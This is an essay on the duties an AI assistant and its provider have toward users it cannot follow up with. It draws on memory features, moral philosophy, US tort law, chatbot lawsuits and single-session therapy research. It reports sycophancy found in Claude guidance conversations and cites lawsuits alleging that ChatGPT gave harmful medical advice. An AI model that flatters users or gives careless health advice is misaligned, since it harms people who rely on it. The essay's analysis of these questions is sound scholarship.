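# What an AI assistant owes a user it will never see again

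## What does it mean that an assistant cannot follow up?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. People ask them about code and recipes, but also about their health, marriages and work. A doctor or counsellor who gives that kind of personal advice often hears how it turned out, but an assistant usually doesn't. What an assistant owes the user in that situation is partly an ethical question and partly an engineering one. Emergency doctors, some therapists and crisis line workers have faced similar questions for decades.

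A user who has been on an antidepressant for eight months feels well and asks an assistant whether to stop. The assistant suggests talking to whoever prescribed it and warns against stopping all at once. The user types "thanks" and closes the window. The assistant had a few hundred words to work with, including the name of the drug, perhaps the dose, and whatever else the user chose to mention. The transcript would be the same whether, three weeks later, the user had tapered off with a doctor's help and was fine, or had stopped that same night and been dizzy and sleepless ever since.

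### What persists, and where

Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and every user of that model gets the same ones. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, write the model's calculation as P(token<sub>t+1</sub> | tokens<sub>≤t</sub>, θ). This is the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given all the tokens so far and the weights θ. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again until the reply is complete. Because the calculation uses only the text and the weights, the user's three bad weeks can affect a later reply only if someone puts them into the text or trains them into the weights.

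A model can use earlier messages in a conversation only because software resends them with each new one. OpenAI's developer guide describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". When a user sends a fifth message, the software also sends the first four and their replies, and the model processes the whole exchange from the beginning. OpenAI's example is a knock-knock joke, which works only if the request includes the earlier lines. The context window limits how much text fits into one request. A stateless model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless outside software stores it and supplies it again.

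Stored memory is that outside software. It saves notes about a user or searches old chats, and adds whatever looks relevant to the text of a new conversation. The model itself remains stateless. As Bertina and Shakeri point out, the system around the model provides the continuity that may make users feel they are talking to a partner who remembers them.

The provider, meaning the company that runs the assistant, may hold chat records, account details and contact details that the model does not see. Chat records can also be used for training. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on. A conversation can therefore affect a later model's weights, but only through what the transcript contains. The antidepressant transcript ends at "thanks", so it doesn't show what happened to the user afterwards.

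### Which assistants remember

By late 2026 a signed-in user of any of the three big assistants can have some form of stored memory. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, though OpenAI cautions that it does not keep every detail. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, but by default it excludes sensitive subjects, including health.

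That default treats two ordinary questions differently. If someone asks Claude whether to leave a job, a new chat a month later may already take the job into account, because Claude saves details such as a user's role and professional situation. If they ask about stopping an antidepressant, Claude's memory will hold no trace of it unless they have switched on a separate setting for sensitive topics, though on a paid plan they could still ask Claude to search for the old chat. OpenAI likewise says it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user asks, but warns on its memory page that sensitive information can end up in memory once someone has shared it. By contrast, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its replies when its Memory feature is on, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. There are good privacy reasons for leaving health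 out, but doing so makes continuity weakest on a subject where a bad outcome can be serious.

Some modes leave nothing for the next conversation. A person who uses ChatGPT without an account gets one chat at a time, and OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* notes that it stays available only for the current browser session. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that temporary chats can read existing memories if the user allows it but never write new ones. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that Claude's incognito chats stay out of both history and memory. The providers still keep copies for a while. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days, Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default, and Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats with the user's account for 72 hours.

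### The model cannot, but the provider might

People often confuse the claim that the model cannot follow up with the claim that nobody can. Follow-up means any later contact that the helper starts, or any later check on what happened to the person. Stored memory is neither, since it does nothing until the user comes back. A model cannot start a contact on its own, because it runs only when software sends it text. But software can do that at a set time, as Gemini's scheduled actions already do, and a provider that has a user's account often has their email address too. Google lists communicating with users among the purposes for which it uses Gemini data.

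Researchers have shown that people will answer when someone follows up. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a trial, run largely from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, in which about 95% of participants took a second survey two to three weeks after a single chat. Those participants had signed up for a study, unlike someone who types a question into a logged-out browser. Google does not associate signed-out use of Gemini with a Google account, so there may be no practical way to reach a person who uses it that way. Whether providers should check on the users they can reach is a separate question, and privacy is a major consideration in answering it.

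OpenAI has built something halfway between memory and follow-up. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or someone else. A specially trained model writes the notes, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT receives them in a later conversation only if they bear on a serious safety concern. Turning memory off does not stop this use. OpenAI reports that on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, safe responses in tests spanning several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

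Those tests scored ChatGPT's replies in conversations designed to resemble high-risk ones, so they provide little evidence about what happened to real users. A note that a user was in despair last Tuesday can help only if the user opens another chat.

### Seeing, correcting, continuing

A helper that cannot follow up loses three abilities. One is seeing the outcome, so neither the helper nor anyone trying to improve it finds out whether the advice was any good. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a million Claude conversations, but acknowledges that transcripts limited what the researchers could learn about how people acted afterwards. They could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead, and they suggest interviewing people later to find out.

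Correcting an error is harder than noticing one. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the antidepressant user that a cold remedy is safe to take with the drug. Somebody may well notice. Google has human reviewers who read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the replies were inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. But Google disconnects those chats from the user's account before sending them to its outside reviewers. This protects privacy, but it also means the reviewers can't warn the user. The improved answer goes into future models but doesn't reach the user, who still has the cold remedy.

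The third ability lost is continuing to help. Coming off a drug takes weeks and leaving a job can take months, and the hard questions tend to come up partway through. Stored memory makes a real difference here for a user who returns, because they don't have to explain everything again. It does much less for the other two abilities, because the returning user may ask about something else and not mention how things went.

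An assistant can correct or clarify its earlier advice within a single conversation. If the user returns to the same thread the next evening to say that they stopped last night and now feel dizzy, the model receives the earlier exchange along with the new message. Providers train models to use this context. OpenAI reports that in long single-conversation tests, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others, because the model more often accounted for how something said earlier changed the meaning of a later request.

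More turns can also make advice worse, because some apparent corrections are just the assistant giving in to the user. Anthropic found sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, in 9% of guidance conversations where the user did not push back and in 18% of those where the user did.

Nothing in the text reliably marks the end of a conversation, either. A user who types "thanks" might return in a minute or never, and the model computes its reply the same way in both cases. A one-shot obligation, a duty that must be met within a single conversation, therefore can't wait until the conversation seems to be ending. If the antidepressant user needs to hear about withdrawal before acting, the assistant has to warn them before they could reasonably leave and act.

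### How many people ask

In June 2026, 34% of US adults said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health and medical reasons, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. These reasons included understanding lab results (20%) and getting information they were uncomfortable talking about (18%). The most important group for follow-up is probably the 15% who used a chatbot to help decide whether to go to a doctor at all. That is about 40 million people, and if the chatbot wrongly reassures one of them, there may be no appointment at which a doctor could catch the mistake.

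Fewer people report using chatbots for emotional support. One in ten US adults did so in a February survey of 5,119 people by Pew Research Center (2026). In Britain, the AI Security Institute found that around a third of respondents had used them this way in the past year, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature. Wording may explain some of the gap, since a single chat counts as use in the past year, but someone who had only one might not say they use chatbots for emotional support. Luettgau and colleagues, drawing on consumer surveys and usage data, estimate that up to 20% of language-model users regularly ask for personal advice.

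Anthropic used conversations rather than people's recollections. It took a million Claude chats from March and April 2026, kept one per user, which left about 639,000, and used an automatic classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do. Roughly 38,000 chats, or 6%, met this definition. Health and wellness made up 27% of these and careers 26%, so the antidepressant question and the job question represent the two largest groups. The definition excluded requests for facts, and many people who want to know whether to stop a drug will phrase their question that way. I would therefore treat 6% as a minimum for Claude, whose users are not a representative sample of the public.

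### Who else gets only one meeting

Three human practices have developed around encounters that may never be repeated. Single-session therapists plan each meeting to do some good even if no other follows. Emergency doctors and nurses send most patients home and must prepare them for the possibility that the diagnosis was wrong. Volunteers and staff on anonymous helplines may never learn their callers' names.

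None of the three closely matches an AI assistant. A clinician can examine the patient, so they don't rely only on what the patient thinks to mention. A therapist in the room can see that a client who says "I'm fine" is crying. Helpline workers are the closest match because they usually have only a voice or text to go on, but they have training and supervision designed for these calls. All three can also consult a colleague when they need expertise they lack. An assistant in an ordinary consumer chat typically can't, so it can only urge the user to find a professional. That advice is of limited help to some users. Anthropic found people telling Claude that they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

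The comparison is still worth making because these practitioners have had to ask whether one meeting does any lasting good, and researchers have tested this in trials.

### How the trials count

Researchers distinguish proximal outcomes, which they measure during or at the end of an encounter, from distal outcomes, which they measure days to years later. Suppose a caller rates their distress at 8 out of 10 when the call begins, 5 when it ends, and 8 again two weeks later. The proximal improvement is 3 points and the distal improvement is zero, but a service that stops asking when the call ends will record only the 3-point improvement and count the call as a success.

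Trials also use different questionnaires, and a 2-point drop may be large on one and trivial on another. The standardised mean difference puts results on a common scale by dividing the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If the treated group averages 12 on a depression scale, the untreated group averages 14, and the standard deviation is 5, the result is (12 − 14) / 5 = −0.4. On symptom scales, a negative value favours the treatment. If the scores follow a bell curve, −0.4 means that the average treated person is doing better than about 66% of the untreated group. This is a modest shift, and the two groups' scores overlap a great deal.

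Many studies report an odds ratio for events that either happen or don't, such as a return to hospital. Suppose 10 of 100 people who received help return, compared with 20 of 100 who received none. The odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11, in the first group and 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.44, where 1 would mean no difference. The chance of returning has halved, from 20% to 10%, but it is easy to misread the odds ratio as a 56% cut in that chance. When events are rare, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the chances. With 1 return in 100 against 2 in 100, the odds ratio is 0.495 and the ratio of the chances is 0.5.

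Sample size also matters. With only 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around that 0.44 runs from about 0.20 to 1.01, which is roughly the range of true values that the data leave plausible. Even if returns to hospital fell by half in a trial this size, we might not quite be able to rule out that the help did nothing.

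## Does a helper owe anything to a stranger they will never meet again?

Philosophers usually test duties to strangers on cases where the helper can see the result, such as a passer-by rescuing a drowning child. The antidepressant user who typed "thanks" and closed the window is a harder case, because any good or harm the advice did came later, where the assistant couldn't see it. The main theories of helping all imply that a helper owes such a person something during the conversation, but they differ on what the helper still owes once the person has gone.

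### The drowning child

The drowning child comes from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), an essay about refugees from East Bengal. Singer's first premise is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. The second is that people who can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance" ought to do it. Muddy clothes matter far less than a child's life, so the passer-by must wade in. Neither premise depends on how near the child is, and Singer concludes that a neighbour's child has no stronger claim than a Bengali "whose name I shall never know".

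Singer's one concession to distance is that people may be better placed to judge what someone nearby needs and to provide it. Distance can therefore affect which help is worth giving, but it doesn't remove the reason to help. The same reasoning applies to time. A sleepless week that starts in three weeks is as bad as one that starts tonight, and if a helper could prevent it with one sentence now, Singer's principle requires them to say it.

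Even a one-sentence warning takes some attention to read, though. Suppose it spares one user in fifty a bad week. The other forty-nine have to read it too, and if every reply carries ten such warnings, people will start skipping them, including the person who needed one. If we count lost attention as a burden, the principle favours a few well-chosen warnings over a complete list.

Many readers find Singer's principle too demanding because, applied to famine, it would require them to give away much of what they own. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a narrower duty to help. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. One of these, the rescue principle, requires people to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when they can do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice.

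Coming off an antidepressant badly is miserable, but it usually isn't a dire plight. Scanlon has a second principle for smaller stakes, with an example that fits an AI assistant well. Someone realises during a conversation that they have information that would save the other person a great deal of time and effort. Scanlon thinks it would be wrong to withhold it out of indifference, unless there is a compelling reason to. Neither principle requires the helper to look the person up a month later. Both apply to what the helper knows while they can still talk to the person, including what is likely to happen afterwards.

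### Kant and Noddings

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a prosperous person who sees others struggling and decides not to harm them, but not to help them either. Kant argues that nobody can rationally will that everyone live this way, because anyone may need help one day and would have willed that nobody give it. The resulting duty of beneficence is imperfect, which means that people must make others' happiness one of their aims but have latitude over whom to help and how much. The duty not to lie is perfect and allows no such latitude.

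On this view, the duty of beneficence doesn't end when the user leaves, because it was never an obligation to that one person that a good answer could fulfill. But the user can't demand a call next month, and the helper may help someone else instead. The user can demand honesty for as long as the conversation lasts, so a helper who presents a guess about drug interactions as settled fact has failed them, however kind the wording.

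In *Caring* (1984), a founding work of care ethics, Nel Noddings describes caring as a relation between two people. The carer attends closely to the other person's situation and becomes ready to act for their sake. The relation is complete only when the other person recognises the care and responds in some way, as when a baby settles or a pupil asks a better question. This is the most awkward answer for a helper who loses contact, because they may never see a response.

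Noddings concluded that people in rich countries have no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because they could not complete that caring without abandoning others they already have obligations to. Singer concluded nearly the opposite. Noddings treated a stranger at the door differently, writing that caring people dread such arrivals because they can't easily turn them away. Her *Starting at Home* (2002) gave more weight to concern for distant people, mainly as a motive for building institutions that can care for them directly.

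An assistant's user is like a stranger at the door who soon leaves. On Noddings's account, the obligation to such a person is strong while they are there and weakens when they can no longer respond. "Thanks" is a response, but it reveals little, since people type it whether or not the advice made sense to them. A language model probably cannot care in Noddings's sense, which depends on the carer's inner state. Still, her account explains why advice that is correct for a typical patient can fail the person who asked, and why that person's replies are the best available sign of whether it has.

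### The washed-out bridge

Suppose a hiker asks a local for the shortest way to the next village, and the local knows that a flood has washed away the footbridge two hours up the path. The two will never meet again, and the local won't be at the river to warn the hiker, so the local should mention the bridge now. For Singer and Scanlon, then, never seeing someone again changes when and how a helper has to meet the duty, but hardly changes the duty itself.

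It's different if the local remembers the bridge an hour after the hiker has left. Most philosophers accept that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so a local who can't reach the hiker has no duty to tell them. If the hiker left a phone number, the local should ring. A local who refused to take the number because calls are a nuisance has a weaker excuse than one who never had the chance. A stateless model can't contact a user after the conversation ends, but its provider often can.

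### What the law requires once help has begun

Common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, demands much less than these philosophers do. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), the American Law Institute's summary of the US rules, doesn't bind courts, but they often follow it. Under section 314, knowing that someone needs help does not by itself create a duty to give it. In the Institute's example, a bystander sees a blind man about to step in front of a car and could stop him with a word, but is not liable for staying silent. The law makes exceptions for special relationships, such as that between innkeeper and guest. Vermont, however, fines people who fail to give reasonable help in an emergency, and France and Germany treat that failure as a crime.

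The position changes once someone starts to help. Under Section 323, anyone who undertakes, paid or unpaid, to provide services that they should recognise as necessary for another person's protection must use reasonable care. If they don't, they are liable for the resulting physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk or the harm happened because the other person relied on them.

Section 324 covers people who take charge of someone helpless. They must take reasonable care while the person is in their charge, and they are liable if they stop helping and this leaves the person worse off than before they stepped in. Otherwise, a volunteer can normally stop and has no general duty to follow up.

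Suppose the assistant had answered the antidepressant question with a two-week schedule for coming off the drug, which was too fast for this user, and had left out withdrawal symptoms. The user follows it, becomes dizzy in the second week and breaks a wrist falling on the stairs. Under section 314, the provider had no duty to answer questions about drugs. But by supplying a personal schedule, it arguably undertook a service that it should have recognised as necessary for the user's safety, and so had to use reasonable care.

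The schedule was carelessly written, so liability depends on what the user would have done without it. If they had been about to stop that night, even a hasty taper may have lowered the risk, and the claim that the provider increased it fails. But if they cancelled a doctor's appointment on Thursday because the schedule looked complete, they were harmed by relying on it, and the claim could succeed.

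Section 324 would rarely apply, because an adult who is typing questions usually isn't helpless. A closer case would be a user in an acute crisis who ends a call with a friend to keep chatting with the assistant, then hits a usage limit that closes the conversation. A court may well not find that a chat program had taken charge of the user. But the user is no longer talking to either the friend or the assistant, and is worse off than if the assistant had never replied.

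Courts now have cases of this kind. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice caused him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The pastor's claim shows how reliance can do damage even when the advice involves no drug or procedure, because the person stops looking for help elsewhere.

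### How far ahead a helper must look

Foreseeability limits how far into the future the duty reaches. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have anticipated at the time, so they hold a helper who never learns the outcome to the same standard as one who does. Withdrawal is easy to anticipate, since doctors routinely warn about it. By contrast, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the plans of the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and had no duty to warn. It has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

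Whether reliance was reasonable also matters, particularly under section 311 of the Restatement, which covers physical harm caused by careless false information. Providers can point to their notices that assistants make mistakes, but their marketing may undercut those notices. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, arguing in part that the company falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable" (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

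All these sections concern physical harm, so section 323 does not protect someone who leaves a steady job on careless advice and ends up in debt. Singer and Scanlon do not limit the ethical duty to physical harm, so it covers many more conversations than the legal one.

### Who bears the duty?

A model cannot own property, pay damages or appear in court, and a stateless one retains nothing about the person it harmed. Bertina and Shakeri call the result "advisory intimacy without a subject": the user feels that someone understands them, but nobody takes responsibility for the advice as a counsellor would. They draw on earlier work about "responsibility gaps", which arise when a learning system is so unpredictable that no single person seems to be to blame. They see responsibility as spread across designers, providers, regulators and the user.

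They are right that responsibility is blurred, but that doesn't let a company disown its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay.

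In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues make the moral case for a similar conclusion. They argue that AI companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms, even though the companies can't fully control what a chatbot produces, and they compare chatbots with novels and video games. Observers linked Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) to suicides among young men, but Goethe could not rewrite the copies readers already had. Game developers can patch a game after release. AI companies have less control over content because each user helps to shape it, but they can still add safeguards, adjust the model and monitor how people use it.

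The argument is strongest where monitoring would reveal the danger, as when a user describes a delusion that grows from week to week. It is weaker for the antidepressant user, whose transcript looks the same whether things went well or badly. In that case, the provider's responsibility has to rest on what it could have predicted.

*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) examined OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and found that none of their websites identified the staff, managers or directors accountable for responsible AI. The researchers also asked older and newer models the same questions. Gemini 2.5's answer assigned responsibilities to AI systems, while Gemini 3's assigned them to developers and organisations. GPT-5's answer likewise denied that AI systems have moral or legal responsibilities. These answers are evidence of how the companies train their models,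 but they don't settle who is responsible.

Even if the duty falls on the provider, it still matters how the assistant should behave, because the provider has no employee in the conversation. It can meet its duty to the antidepressant user only through the text the model generates, so people at the company have to decide beforehand what a good reply would contain. Hospitals do something similar when they write discharge protocols, and doctors can argue about whether a protocol is good without blaming the protocol. Developers already write norms of this kind for their models. To say that an assistant "owes" a user a warning is then shorthand for saying that the provider owes the user that warning.

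### A general duty of care

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, want legislators to put a broad duty on providers of companion chatbots, which are designed for sustained social interaction. Providers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. In many areas of law, someone who profits from the reliance of a less powerful party takes on obligations in return, and Fraser and colleagues argue that companies selling artificial friendship should too.

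Fraser and colleagues expect providers to object that such an open duty would leave them unsure of their liability. They note that Britain originally aimed for a broad duty of care for online platforms, but under this kind of pressure adopted fairly specific rules that protect any company that complies. Fraser and colleagues would keep specific rules for known risks, but complying with them would not be enough to fulfill the duty. They suggest that courts could limit the duty's scope with familiar concepts such as reasonableness, and they leave the full theory for later work.

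Their proposal only partly fits one-off advice, because much of the case for it rests on dependence that builds up over time. The antidepressant user doesn't depend on the assistant in that way. But the user may still rely on it for a single evening, and could cancel an appointment in that time.

### Raine and the new statutes

The best-known US case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Under strict liability, a plaintiff can win without proving carelessness if the product was defective. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence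 Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Even if that count is right, repeating a referral may not be enough when the person keeps coming back without having acted on it.

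*Raine* is now one of a large group of cases. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate it with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The Raines had opposed the coordination, which OpenAI supported. California's Judicial Council has since centralised the cases in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs. The group filed four more suits there in October and expects them to join the others.

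No court has ruled on what OpenAI owed Adam Raine. In early 2026 the court hearing the case had not resolved duty, defect or causation, according to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq, and no US court had adopted a general duty for AI companies. On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. A separate wrongful-death suit against OpenAI could produce an answer first, since a federal judge has refused to pause it, the Daily Journal reported.

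The plaintiffs who asked for coordination listed persistent memory among ChatGPT's harmful features, alleging that it "stockpiled intimate personal details" and helped foster dependency. But an assistant would also need memory to take account of how someone was doing last week, so a provider that wants to look after returning users could end up having to defend that feature.

State legislatures have moved faster than the courts. In 2026 they considered around 100 chatbot bills, and 16 had become law by the end of July, according to JCOTS. New York and California had led the way in 2025. New York requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, and to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and an annual report to the state's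 Office of Suicide Prevention. That report must include how many crisis referrals were issued, which doesn't show whether anyone used them.

Both laws focus on lasting relationships. California's definition of a companion chatbot includes the ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, and New York's includes retaining information from earlier sessions. An assistant that keeps nothing between chats may fall outside both. JCOTS suggests that Virginia consider exempting chatbots that don't remember users' earlier sessions. This approach makes sense if the danger is dependence, but it does little to protect a person who asks one question, gets a bad answer and acts on it.

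Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, although the House had approved the KIDS Act, which includes chatbot protections for minors. Another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health but would block state laws on the same matters.

### The autonomy objection

Some people will find this concern intrusive. An adult who asks how to stop taking a drug or whether to leave a job hasn't asked to be looked after. A helper who worries about the next ten years may start to withhold information or nag, and a company that does this to millions of people has more influence than any interfering relative. A similar objection could also be raised under US law. JCOTS notes that the First Amendment protects a right to listen as well as to speak, which might limit how far states can restrict chatbots, though it thinks it is too early to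 know whether anyone will sue on that basis.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant wrote that we can do good to others only according to those people's own idea of happiness, except for young children and people who have lost their reason. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers a way to apply this. If someone is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, others should warn the person and let them decide.

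A one-time helper mostly owes warnings like this. The antidepressant user can still stop tonight after being told about withdrawal, but they will have a better idea of what they are choosing. Leaving the warning out to respect their autonomy would be odd, since they would then decide without a fact they would almost certainly want.

The reply is weaker when people disagree about what counts as a bad outcome. Hardly anyone wants withdrawal symptoms, but plenty of people would accept a lower salary for work they enjoy. An assistant that treats the pay cut as a harm to prevent is applying its developer's values to the user's life. Mill's rule also assumes an adult who can weigh the risk. A user may be fourteen, or too distressed to think clearly. A doctor can often see that in person, but an assistant will find it much harder to tell from a few typed sentences.

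## How much can a single therapy session change?

What an assistant owes its users depends partly on how much good one conversation can do. Therapists have studied this for decades because so many of their clients come only once. The most common number of sessions people attend is one, as the psychologist Jessica Schleider explains in Northwestern University's *When it comes to therapy sessions, sometimes just one can help*.

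Most treatment plans assume many more than one session. Schleider and Weisz (2017) report in *Little Treatments, Promising Effects?* that the average treatment for young people's psychiatric problems calls for 16.5 sessions, while young people at US outpatient clinics attend an average of 3.9. A first appointment often goes to forms, history and diagnosis, which makes sense if a second one follows but otherwise leaves the client without help.

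*Effectiveness of single-session therapy for adult common mental disorders* (Kim, Ryu and Chibanda, 2023) cites evidence that 68% to 88% of people who stopped therapy after one session were satisfied with it, although services have tended to regard them as dropouts. Satisfied people haven't necessarily got better. Therapy apps haven't solved the attendance problem. The median app keeps only 4% of its users after 15 days, according to *Bridging the gap*, a paper on young people's mental health care in Australia.

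### Planning for one meeting

A single-session intervention is a structured programme designed for one encounter. Typically the client chooses one thing to work on, learns one relevant skill or idea, and leaves with a plan, preferably in writing. They know they can come back. De Ossorno Garcia, Edbrooke-Childs and colleagues (2023) explain in *Examining concurrent validity and item selection of the Session Wants and Needs* that some therapists prefer the name "one-at-a-time" therapy because "single session" sounds as if the client can't return.

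The study covered sessions at Kooth, a free British service where young people chat anonymously by text with a counsellor. Before the chat, the young person looks through six themes and chooses up to three aims, such as "Feel better" or "Find ways I can help myself", or writes their own. The counsellor sees these aims, considers whether they are realistic for one session, and watches for signs of danger. When the chat ends, after 52 minutes on average, the young person scores their progress on the aims. Counsellors recorded suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 31% of the chats, so not all the cases are mild. Some users also return, including one who had 26 chats in six months.

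Other programmes have no counsellor. Schleider's laboratory offers four online, each of which takes about 15 minutes and focuses on one skill or idea. One of them, Project ABC (Action Brings Change), teaches behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people do more of what they enjoy or value instead of waiting until they feel better.

Suppose a 15-year-old who has quit the swimming team and stopped answering friends opens Project ABC late one evening. The teenager first learns that low mood makes people withdraw, and that withdrawing cuts them off from the things that used to lift their mood, so a change in what they do can come before a change in how they feel. Asked which parts of life matter to them, or used to, the teenager chooses friends. They then plan a few specific activities, such as messaging one old teammate on Saturday morning. For each activity, they write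 down what good might come of it, what is likely to get in the way, and what they will do when that happens. If the obstacle is "I'll think she's annoyed with me", the answer might be to write the message on Friday so that they only have to press send on Saturday.

A therapist with a second appointment could ask how Saturday went and fix the plan if it had failed. Nobody will follow up on this plan, so the teenager has to think beforehand about how it is most likely to fail. Even 15 minutes may be more than people will spend on a website. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) reports a test of three programmes, including a version of Project ABC, that each took five to eight minutes.

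### What the trials found

*Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement* (Schleider, Zapata and colleagues, 2025) is an umbrella review of 24 reviews, which covered 415 trials. Twenty of the reviews reported a benefit on at least one outcome, such as anxiety, depression or substance use. That is a lenient test, because a programme can pass it by helping with one problem and failing on several others. Twelve of the reviews pooled their trials statistically, and across these the standardised mean difference between single sessions and control conditions was −0.25.

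With a difference of −0.25, if you picked at random one person who had a session and one who didn't, the person who had the session would be better off about 57% of the time. If sessions did nothing, it would be 50%.

Full courses of therapy don't do much better on this scale. The Mental Elf, a British site that summarises mental health research, compares the −0.25 with −0.34 from recent umbrella reviews of multi-session therapy, which would raise the 57% to just under 60%. The figures come from different trials and perhaps quite different patients, so the gap is only a rough guide. Four meta-analyses compared single and multiple sessions directly. Two found no significant difference, one favoured several sessions, and one favoured a single session of motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor draws out a person's own reasons to change. Schleider and her co-authors propose single sessions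 as an addition to longer therapy, not a replacement for it.

The trials most like a chat with an assistant involve no therapist. *Self-administered single-session interventions for mental health in young people* (Ball, Meiser-Stedman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 randomised trials with 5,628 participants aged 8 to 25. The shortest programme took one minute, and none took more than an hour. The pooled effect was −0.24 for anxiety (11 trials) and −0.11 for depression (17 trials). By the same calculation as before, a young person who used one of these programmes would be less depressed than one who didn't about 53% of the time.

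A new programme may do less well than even these averages suggest. Ball and colleagues calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the true effect in a new, similar trial would probably fall. The interval runs from −0.67 to 0.19 for anxiety and from −0.42 to 0.19 for depression, so both include no effect and a slight worsening of symptoms. About a quarter of the trials were at high risk of bias, largely because of missing data. Leaving out a trial of 578 adolescents with self-injurious thoughts or behaviour makes the pooled effect on depression larger, which may mean that young people at greater risk benefit less.

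The benefit of a single session depends a good deal on the alternative. In the 50 youth trials that Schleider and Weisz pooled, single sessions beat no treatment or a waiting list by 0.41 standard deviations, but beat active controls, such as a placebo form of therapy or educational material, by only 0.14. Some of the benefit probably comes from spending half an hour on a problem and expecting help, whatever the method. A researcher testing whether behavioural activation works has to subtract that part, but a teenager on a waiting list would still benefit from it. Programmes with a therapist did somewhat better than those without (0.33 versus 0.21), though the difference could easily be chance.

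The kind of problem mattered more. Effects in these trials were largest for anxiety and conduct problems, at more than half a standard deviation, and close to zero for substance abuse, at 0.08. The effects for depression were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### How long the effects last

Ball and colleagues used the earliest measurement available from each trial so that differences in follow-up time would not affect the comparison. In 16 of the 25 trials, that measurement came straight after the programme. Many depression questionnaires cover the past two weeks, so someone who completes one ten minutes after a session is mostly describing life before it. The −0.11 is therefore a weak guide to how these young people were doing a month or two later, when the effect could have been larger or smaller.

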